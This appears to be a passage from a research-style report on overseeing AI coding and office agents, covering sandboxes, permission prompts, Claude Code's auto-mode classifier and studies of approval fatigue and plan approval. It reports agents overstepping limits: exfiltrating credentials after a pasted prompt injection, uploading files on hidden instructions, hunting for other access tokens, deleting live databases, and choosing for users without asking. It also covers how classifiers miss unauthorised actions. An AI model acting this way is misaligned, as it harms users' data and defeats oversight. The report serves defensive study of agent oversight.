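Instructions also give no protection when the user is the source of the harmful request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only technical limits on file and network access could have stopped it.

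Enforced limits block useful actions along with harmful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since users have to configure each new capability. A user who tires of this work may turn the limits off.

### Sandboxes as a split by channel

A sandbox is a technically enforced limit on what an agent can reach. It lets the agent work freely on some channels and reserves others for the person. The table shows a typical division, using methods from several products.

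| Channel | Agent | Person | How the limit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Edits the project folder | Controls the rest of the computer | The operating system blocks changes elsewhere |
| Network | Reaches approved addresses, or none | Approves new addresses | A separate program checks each connection |
| Credentials | Has none, or a restricted one | Holds the real passwords and tokens | A program outside the sandbox adds the real credential to permitted requests |
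| Production data | Uses a test database or a read-only copy | Changes the live data | The agent has no connection that can write to the live database |
| Publishing | Submits code to one branch (a separate line of work) | Releases the software | A program checks which branch the agent is submitting to |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the methods for credentials and publishing, which come from the cloud version of Claude Code. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox is particularly useful because the agent can't misuse or leak a credential it never has.

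Sandboxes also reduce the number of permission prompts, which ask the person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut these prompts by 84 percent. Users who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure that or whether the agent does less harm.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it covers the shell commands (text commands to the operating system) that the agent runs and any programs those commands start. The agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages work outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. Add-on servers that connect the agent to other software also run outside it, with the user's full access.

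Anthropic's documentation describes other exceptions. The agent can ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and in the mode that skips permission checks, the retry runs without a prompt. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Users can change both settings, but someone who has only switched the sandbox on may think it covers more than it does. To put everything behind one boundary, users have to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer.

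OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings for the company's coding agent, Codex. The sandbox mode controls what the agent can reach, and the approval policy controls when it must ask for permission. By default, Codex can change files only in the project folder, has no network access, and asks before going beyond those limits.

| What the agent can reach | If it asks when it needs more | If it never asks |
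|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reads files, and asks before editing, running commands or using the network | Can only read |
| Project folder | Edits and runs commands in the folder, and asks before going further | Does the same work, but can't go further |
| Everything | – | Has no sandbox and no approvals, which OpenAI advises against |

The middle row shows why it helps to keep the two settings separate. An agent that never asks for approval but can't leave the project folder can do less damage than one that asks and gets careless approval to go further. The first agent's user has given up the chance to extend its reach during the task, a decision that the second agent's user keeps and may make badly.

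Codex also makes some files in the project folder read-only, including those that store its version history. In the cloud version, a setup program can use passwords and other secrets while it prepares the workspace, but the system removes them before the agent starts. More recent permission profiles let users set rules for particular files and web domains, according to *Codex Permission Profiles*. For example, a user can let the agent read the project but not the files where programmers often keep passwords.

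### How one channel opens another

In software, access to one channel can give an agent full control of another. The clearest case is permission to run any program. A Python program can change files, connect to the internet and start other programs, so without a sandbox, an agent allowed to run Python without asking can do nearly everything the user's own account can do. Users may not realize this if they think of running Python as one permission among many.

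Many users have granted such permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for programs such as Python that were "essentially equivalent in practice". If those are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of users with rules, about 24 percent of all active users had a broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

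Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default on several plans. In auto mode, another AI model checks the agent's commands. Anthropic had a reason to present manual permissions as weak, but it also had direct records of the settings. The new default may have changed the figures since then, especially because auto mode sets aside the broadest rules.

A sandbox can also leak if it restricts only file access or only network access. With network access, an agent can more easily leak private files, as in the earlier example of the company's files. With unrestricted file access, it can change the settings or startup files that later commands use, which can open up the network. Anthropic therefore considers a sandbox effective only if it limits both. An agent can also exploit exceptions to the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation warns about letting a trusted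 tool run outside the sandbox when the tool takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, because the agent can edit that file and then run the tool.

An approved web address can also allow more than the designer intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's servers because it needed them to function. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox let the files through because their destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now treats every approved address as permission to use everything the address offers. It fixed this case by rejecting requests that carry anyone else's key.

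Designers can check for such leaks by drawing the channels as a diagram, with an arrow from one channel to another wherever control of the first lets the agent produce the effects of the second. If A is the set of channels the agent holds, and R(A) is everything it can reach from them by following the arrows, the split works only if

R(A) contains no effect reserved for the person

An agent with no production credentials fails this test if it can run commands on a computer where someone has saved them.

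### Assigning the channels of a database migration

A database migration changes how a database is organised, and it shows how the check works in practice. Suppose an online shop stores each customer's full name in one column and wants separate columns for first and last names. The shop's developer might divide the work like this:

| Channel | Holder |
|---|---|
| Editing the project's files, including the migration script | Agent |
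| Running commands on the development computer | Agent |
| Changing the test database | Agent |
| Reading a copy of the live data | Agent |
| Production credentials | Person |
| Backups | Person |
| Running the migration on the live database | Person |
| Publishing the new version of the shop | Person |

Only the person is meant to be able to change the live data, delete backups, publish, or send customers' details outside the company. But each of the agent's channels could lead to at least one of these effects.

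| Agent's channel | Possible route to a reserved effect | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands | It finds a production credential on the computer and deletes live data or backups | Keep production credentials elsewhere, and limit what each one allows |
| Changing the test database | It mistakes the live database for a test one | Give it no connection that can write to the live database |
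| Reading a copy of the live data | It sends customers' details over the network | Remove personal details from the copy, or turn the network off |
| Editing the project's files | It changes a file that the publishing system runs automatically | Make such files read-only for the agent |
| Writing the migration script | The person runs a script that damages the live data | Try the script on a full copy, and make a backup first |

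PocketOS lost its database by the first route. That route may not be rare, since Anthropic reports that its internal incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and searched the computer for other access tokens.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes an example of the second route. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands. To compare two versions of the database's structure, the agent used a tool that needs a disposable "shadow" database and empties it before use. The agent gave the tool the live database as the shadow, and the tool reset all 22 tables. Backups and other sources saved much of the data. The report relies on a single Reddit post, but the danger exists even if some details are wrong, because the tool empties any database it is given as the shadow.

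The third route remains open even with a read-only copy like Replit's, which stops the agent from changing the live data but still contains the same private customer names.

The developer can block the first four routes by technical means. They can't block the last, where the agent writes a script that the person runs with their own authority, because the script has to change the live data to be useful. Replit's system has the same weakness. Its agent can't change the production database directly, but changes it makes to the structure of the development database carry over when the person publishes. The system flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the person has renamed a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the system drops the old column and its data.

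The person's approval is therefore the only protection left on this route, and its value depends on what they know about the script. Suppose the test database has 20 invented customers, all with a first and a last name, while 150 of the shop's 10,000 real customers have entered only one name. The script could pass every test and still fail on those 150. If the developer first runs it on a full copy of the live data and counts the empty fields, they can find the problem before it does any harm. Replit offers a temporary copy of the production system for this kind of trial.

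The developer can also make a mistake easier to undo by splitting the migration into two steps. The first step adds the new columns and copies the names into them but keeps the old column, so the shop still has the original names if something goes wrong. The developer can wait to run the second step, which deletes the old column, until the shop has run on the new columns for a few weeks.

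## Coding agents: approving commands compared with approving plans

A developer who approves a migration script protects the shop's data only if they read it properly. Coding agents ask for approval often, usually for something as small as a single command. Some can also present a plan before they start, so that the person can approve the whole approach at once. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, people using Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans.

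### What the rejection rates mean

Anthropic's interpretation, which the gap supports, is that people think about plans but approve commands without much thought. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands a coding agent runs are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent.

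People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger. The way Claude Code presents plans may also raise the 39 percent figure. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can accept the plan and let the agent carry it out, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. Someone who likes most of the plan may choose the last option to adjust one detail. If Anthropic counts that as a rejection, many of the rejections may be ordinary revisions. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to be consulted, while permission prompts interrupt them without being asked for.

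Still, asking for a revision takes some reading, and other evidence suggests people put more effort into planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimate who made each one. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is roughly a split by channel, though nobody had formally assigned the channels.

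Independent studies also found that developers tend to keep control of planning. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers concentrated on supervising the planning stage so they would have less to supervise later. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about 11 kinds of work. Only 34 percent gave agents a lot of autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53 percent in testing.

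Plans are probably also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give the person the most information, while a raw one-line command, the most common kind of request, gives very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the code that the script will run.

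A plan describes what the agent intends to do, but it doesn't stop the agent from doing something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that even experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to the agent's actions. PocketOS's agent decided to delete the database only after it ran into a problem partway through its task, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have mentioned deleting anything.

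### One dangerous command in each session

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study:

1. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code or real projects.
2. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.
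4. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands instead of the user.

The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
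| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, perhaps because some of the commands looked harmless to both.

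The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

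The testers also risked nothing, because deleting files in a test environment harms nobody, and a tester who realised this might have approved almost anything. Developers working on their own code have more reason to be careful. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them. The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable attempts to solve a problem. The true rate for developers at work could therefore be well above 13.6 percent, but the experiment gives little reason to think that it is high.

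In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, and 21 percent said they did so even when the agent wanted to read passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Close review of actions matters because the finished code may show no trace of a command that deleted data or exposed a password.

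Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though they don't claim that awareness makes people careless.

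*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work on time, rather than because they have come to trust it.

### Showing the consequences

People judge an agent's requests better when the approval prompt gives them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a report, which seems fine, but it put the individual invoices in that report several steps earlier.

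The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

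Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the facts together may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The better prompts also took longer to read. At these speeds, a person answering 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on the first kind and 55 on the last, so the extra detail makes more sense for a few important decisions than for every command.

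Even with the short description, the volunteers stopped 45 percent of the unsafe requests, more than three times the testers' rate. One possible reason is that half of the requests they saw deserved a refusal, and they knew that judging requests was their whole job. The testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to what developers face. The two studies also used different people, tasks and requests, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the rarity of dangerous commands alone.

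### How auto mode divides the work

With manual approval, the person can veto each command before it runs. Auto mode gives most of those vetoes to the classifier, and has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions in Claude Code on every plan. Anthropic's documentation describes how it handles an action:

1. The user's own rules allow or forbid some actions outright, and can require a prompt for others.
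2. The agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check.
3. The classifier judges almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the person gets permission prompts again. Approving the action in the prompt restarts auto mode.

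According to Anthropic's account of building the system, the classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages the agent has read, which makes it harder for an attacker to influence it with hidden instructions.

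In Anthropic's early tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, compared with 8.5 percent for the first stage alone. But they missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent tried to take a dangerous action the user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't necessarily authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

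By default, auto mode blocks many kinds of action, such as releasing software or running a migration in production, or deleting cloud storage in bulk. The user can lift some of these blocks by naming the specific action, but a general "go ahead" isn't enough. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve other actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. To do one of those, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

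This leaves the following division:

| Channel | Who controls it in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal and any limits | Person |
| Approving the plan | Person, if they ask for one |
| Editing most files in the project | Agent, with no check beforehand |
| Running ordinary commands | Agent, if the classifier allows it |
| Changing production systems | Person, who can authorise a specific change |
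| Sending private data outside | Person, outside auto mode |
| Stopping the agent | Person |

Limits that the user states in conversation have more effect than they did in the Replit incident. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, the classifier should block any attempt to publish. But a code freeze would be only partly enforced, because the agent can edit project files without going through the classifier. The classifier can also lose a limit if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message that stated it. To guarantee that an action is blocked, the user has to add a rule that denies it.

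People can combine the two kinds of approval by accepting a plan and letting the agent carry it out in auto mode, which is the first option Claude Code normally offers when it presents a plan. The Shift+Tab shortcut creates a small risk of mode confusion because it normally switches between modes but approves a plan when one is waiting for approval. Someone who only wants to leave planning mode could start the agent working by accident.

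Some users keep control of particular kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action himself. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't want the agent to speak for him. Anthropic published these success stories to promote auto mode, but the choices make sense, because both people reserved actions whose effects would reach beyond their own work and might be hard to undo.

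### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for harm.

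Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action (a score of at least 7) that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4 percent. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions but 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then contain such an action. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates.

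Users also chose which mode to use. If many of them switch to manual approval for production systems, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm even if approval works well. Many users also had rules that let commands run without a prompt, so a person didn't necessarily see every command in a manual session. The comparison shows that serious harm still happens under manual approval, but it is weak evidence that switching to auto mode would have prevented it.

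Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers can leave agents running for longer. It also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented dangerous actions, and the share that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three models it tested in auto mode. But Anthropic commissioned that evaluation, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, said he wanted more independent confirmation. In an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of auto mode missed most of the unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks.

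The case against relying on people to approve every command is stronger than the case that auto mode is safe. The tester study compared auto mode with people who mostly weren't paying close attention, and a careful expert might do better than either. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work that the agent does before it stops or hands back to the user.)

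Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but people also interrupt for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

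Wu and colleagues found less evidence that people take extra precautions when they give agents more freedom. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of other safeguards. In their survey, 65 percent cited the agent misunderstanding the task or going in the wrong direction as a reason to intervene, while 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command.

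Interrupting also works only if the person notices the problem in time. A developer who is watching closely might stop a bad code change, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left almost no chance of stopping it once it started. Many developers don't watch closely. An engineer in Vorwerck's article usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to, and he once left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. He can stop each agent, but most of the time he doesn't know enough about what it is doing to tell whether he should.

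### How supervision can wear people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent gradually damages the abilities that oversight depends on. A person who approves requests all day gets tired and starts relying on quick judgements. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and lose track of the details. When something goes wrong, they are badly prepared to deal with it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983 and called it one of the ironies of automation.

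If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. More approvals would then make the agent look better while its supervisors understood less. This is a particular concern when people approve plans, because an agent may get approval more easily by leaving out an awkward step. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

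Their evidence for lasting damage is also indirect, since much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from people using AI to write, and from users' own accounts. The drop from 17 to 5 percent in the tester study fits their claim about fatigue, but a single session can't show whether people lose skills over months. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which does suggest a loss of scrutiny. But people also take shortcuts because they are busy, so this doesn't prove that using agents caused the problem.

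One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. This difference is real, but the objection has some support. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which suggests that at least some of them are learning where their attention is useful.

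Mitchell and colleagues also accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can fix a long shift or a supervisor who lacks the right skills. They recommend changes to both the software and the job:

- The person writes down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that the person can judge them as a whole.
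- Supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The employer plants known errors in the agent's output to check whether supervisors catch them.

People may dislike the measures that make them think harder, and an employer could misuse records of missed errors to judge staff performance. But planted errors give direct evidence of whether someone is paying attention, which approval rates don't. Anthropic's swapped prompt worked the same way, but it planted a dangerous command rather than a dangerous step in a plan, so the experiment can't show whether the people who reject 39 percent of plans would catch the dangerous ones.

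## Web and office agents: the person settles the plan, the agent carries it out

In an experiment with an office assistant, researchers knew which plans were faulty, so the results give some idea of whether people catch bad plans. People trusted the faulty plans about as often as the correct ones. Even when a plan was correct, the agent still had to make choices that could spoil the result.

### Dividing work by stage

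*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) contains the best-known scheme for dividing a task by stage. It lists four stages that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be fully manual, fully automatic or somewhere in between.

An agent that books a flight searches for flights, compares them, chooses one and pays. A person who approves its plan decides before the agent has found any flights, and the agent then carries out all four stages, including choosing the flight. Approving a plan therefore gives the person less control than making the decision in the older scheme, where the deciding stage comes after the information has arrived.

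Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied a simulated control task in which the division of work between person and computer changed over time. Operators kept better track of the situation when the computer helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carrying out actions. This suggests that people may lose track of a task when an agent does the searching and acting and leaves them only a decision at the start.

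The result may not apply to web and office tasks, because an operator has to keep up with a changing process, while someone planning a trip can usually wait. Jamieson and Skraaning share Kaber's own later doubts about whether such models describe how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens's *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) defends a version of these models that treats the degree of automation as a trade-off. Experiments with language-model agents are better evidence here than either side's models.

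### Trusting a faulty plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested 248 people recruited online, each of whom did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulation:

1. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps. About half of the people could edit, add, delete or split steps, and the rest had to accept the plan.
2. The agent turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a flight. Half of the people checked each action and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. For the rest, the agent ran without checks.
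3. Once the actions began, nobody could go back and change the plan.

The study had four groups of 60 to 64 people. Three of the six plans had a fault. He et al. scored plans from 1 to 5. The table shows these scores and how often each group got the right result.

| Task | Fault in the agent's plan | Plan score, before and after editing | No involvement | Checks actions | Edits plan | Does both |
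|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Puts both trades in one step | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Doesn't look up the full card number | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Has an unnecessary last step | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change weekday alarms | None | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | None | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
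| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences in the bottom row are not significant. Editing significantly improved only the currency plan. One step in that plan called for two trades, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it made the first trade and skipped the second. People could fix this by splitting the step, but only about 12 percent of those who could edit the plan ended up with both trades.

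Editing made the repair plan and all three correct plans significantly worse. A plan that already scores 5 can't improve, so any careless edit would lower the average. The credit card and repair plans had room to improve but didn't. For the alarms, editing also significantly reduced the share of correct results. Checking the actions made a significant difference only for the trip to Japan.

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit, 79 to 97 percent trusted each faulty plan, and 81 to 97 percent trusted each correct one. Some of the trust in the faulty plans was reasonable, since the agent usually managed the credit card payment despite the fault. The currency plan never worked for these groups, but 80 to 89 percent of them trusted it. Being able to edit the plans didn't make people's trust more accurate,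 and it made planning more demanding and frustrating. People who could edit also felt less confident about the planning stage.

The currency fault was unusual because the plan did mention both trades, and a reader had to remember from the tutorial that each step allowed only one action. So the study shows that people can't judge a plan from its wording alone if they don't know how the agent will turn it into actions, but not that they would overlook a plainly dangerous step. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, which would directly address that lack of knowledge.

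The participants had little at stake, with a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so its error rates are out of date, though people may still be just as ready to trust a tidy plan.

### What a correct plan leaves open

The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the agent nearly always failed when it worked alone. One step was to show the user the possible itineraries and ask them to pick one. Instead, the agent usually picked one itself, and its wrong choice also affected the hotel booking that followed. Nothing enforced this step, just as nothing enforced the code freeze at Replit. More than three quarters of the people who checked every action still ended up with a wrong result.

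Across the experiment, agents had a top-scoring plan 717 times and still produced a wrong result in 235 of those cases, about a third. Most of these failures must have come from the Japan trip, judging by the success rates in the table. In nearly half of the 235 cases, the agent chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, such as which itinerary to select.

A plan can also leave a choice open without anyone noticing. The flight plan in the study included the step "Select a suitable outbound flight", and a lot can depend on what counts as suitable. Suppose a family approves this plan for a holiday:

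1. Search for return flights to Tokyo on the family's dates.
2. Select suitable flights.
3. Book them.
4. Book hotels within the budget.

The agent finds seats on the same flights at two prices: £4,000 with no refund, or £4,600 with a full refund if the family cancels. If p is the chance that they will have to cancel, the average cost of each fare is

non-refundable: £4,000

refundable: £4,600 × (1 − p)

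The refundable fare is cheaper on average if p is more than 600 / 4,600, or about 13 percent. If one parent is waiting for a date for an operation and p is 30 percent, the refundable fare costs £3,220 on average and saves the family £780. If p is 2 percent, the non-refundable fare saves them £508 on average. The agent can't find p on any website, and the family had no reason to mention it when they approved the plan, because they hadn't seen the two fares.

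The person could have added "refundable fares only" to step 2, but they would have had to think of it in advance, and the instruction might be a bad one if refundable fares cost twice as much. The agent should instead ask them after it has found both fares and before it pays.

Facts can change after approval too. *EnvOS* (2026) describes tests in which information that an agent had already read went out of date without warning. Claude Opus 5 got all ten runs right when the last review step before it acted showed the current information again, and got all ten matching runs wrong without this reminder. A person who had approved the plan at the start could not have prevented these errors. A person asked to confirm the action would also need to see the current information.

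### One final check or several questions

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a precise way to compare these arrangements. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computer science: a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question is real only if different answers can lead to different results, and the option to stop the machine doesn't count. This gives three main arrangements:

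| Arrangement | Real questions to the person | Booking the flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The agent presents one booking, and the family accepts or refuses it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the very end | The agent lists the possible bookings, and the family picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The family answers questions about dates, stops and refunds as the agent finds options |

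If the person can only accept or refuse a plan, their role is trivial monitoring. An editable plan falls between the categories, because the person answers a real question at the start and the machine then does more work. This helps explain why approving a plan can feel like it gives more control than it does. The family's edits would affect the result, but the family would have no say in later choices.

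Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. The person also learns something about what the machine is doing from each real question. Answering questions can be easier than reading a list of options, too, because 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million options, more than anyone could read through. However, they note that when a person and a machine go back and forth many times, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result.

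Their argument is about what an arrangement makes possible, and they don't assume that the person answers correctly. In the study by He and colleagues, participants had the most influence when they could both edit the plan and check the actions, but their average results were not significantly better, statistically, than those of people who left everything to the agent. Asking the person more questions helps only if the questions are about things they know or can find out, such as whether the family might cancel.

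### Changing the plan along the way

Two research systems let people stay involved after they approve the plan. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files:

1. The agent writes a plan in plain language. The user can edit it, and the agent starts only when the user accepts it.
2. The user can pause the agent at any time, take over its browser and then hand it back.
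3. Before each action, a program checks whether it can be undone. The developers have labelled some types of action as always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and these need the user's approval. Scrolling never does. For types in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.
4. If the agent needs a new plan, it asks the user to approve that too.

In the flight example, the third safeguard should stop the agent before it pays. But the costly choice comes earlier, when the agent clicks on one of the two fares, and that click is easy to undo. By the time the family is asked for approval, they may see only a £4,000 booking, with no sign that there was an alternative. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similar complaint about OpenAI's web agent, Operator, which asked for confirmation before placing an order but frustrated people when it chose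 between several valid options without consulting them.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a user's help could improve the agent's results. A second language model played the user and had a human-written solution to each of 162 research and reasoning questions. Success rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent, although the agent asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks. But the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, when the agent had failed to give one. If most of those answers were right, they account for most of the gain. The test shows that a well-informed helper is valuable, but it provides little evidence about whether a real person would notice a mistake.

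They also watched 12 people use the system for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. People often edited the plans beforehand to add their own preferences, and ten also made changes while the agent was working, with mixed success. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action.

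Some mistakes came from assumptions that weren't in the plan. The agent assumed one user lived outside Washington state when it looked up the aquarium's prices. Another user noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's own website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." That user could have stepped in but chose not to, perhaps because nothing depended on the answer.

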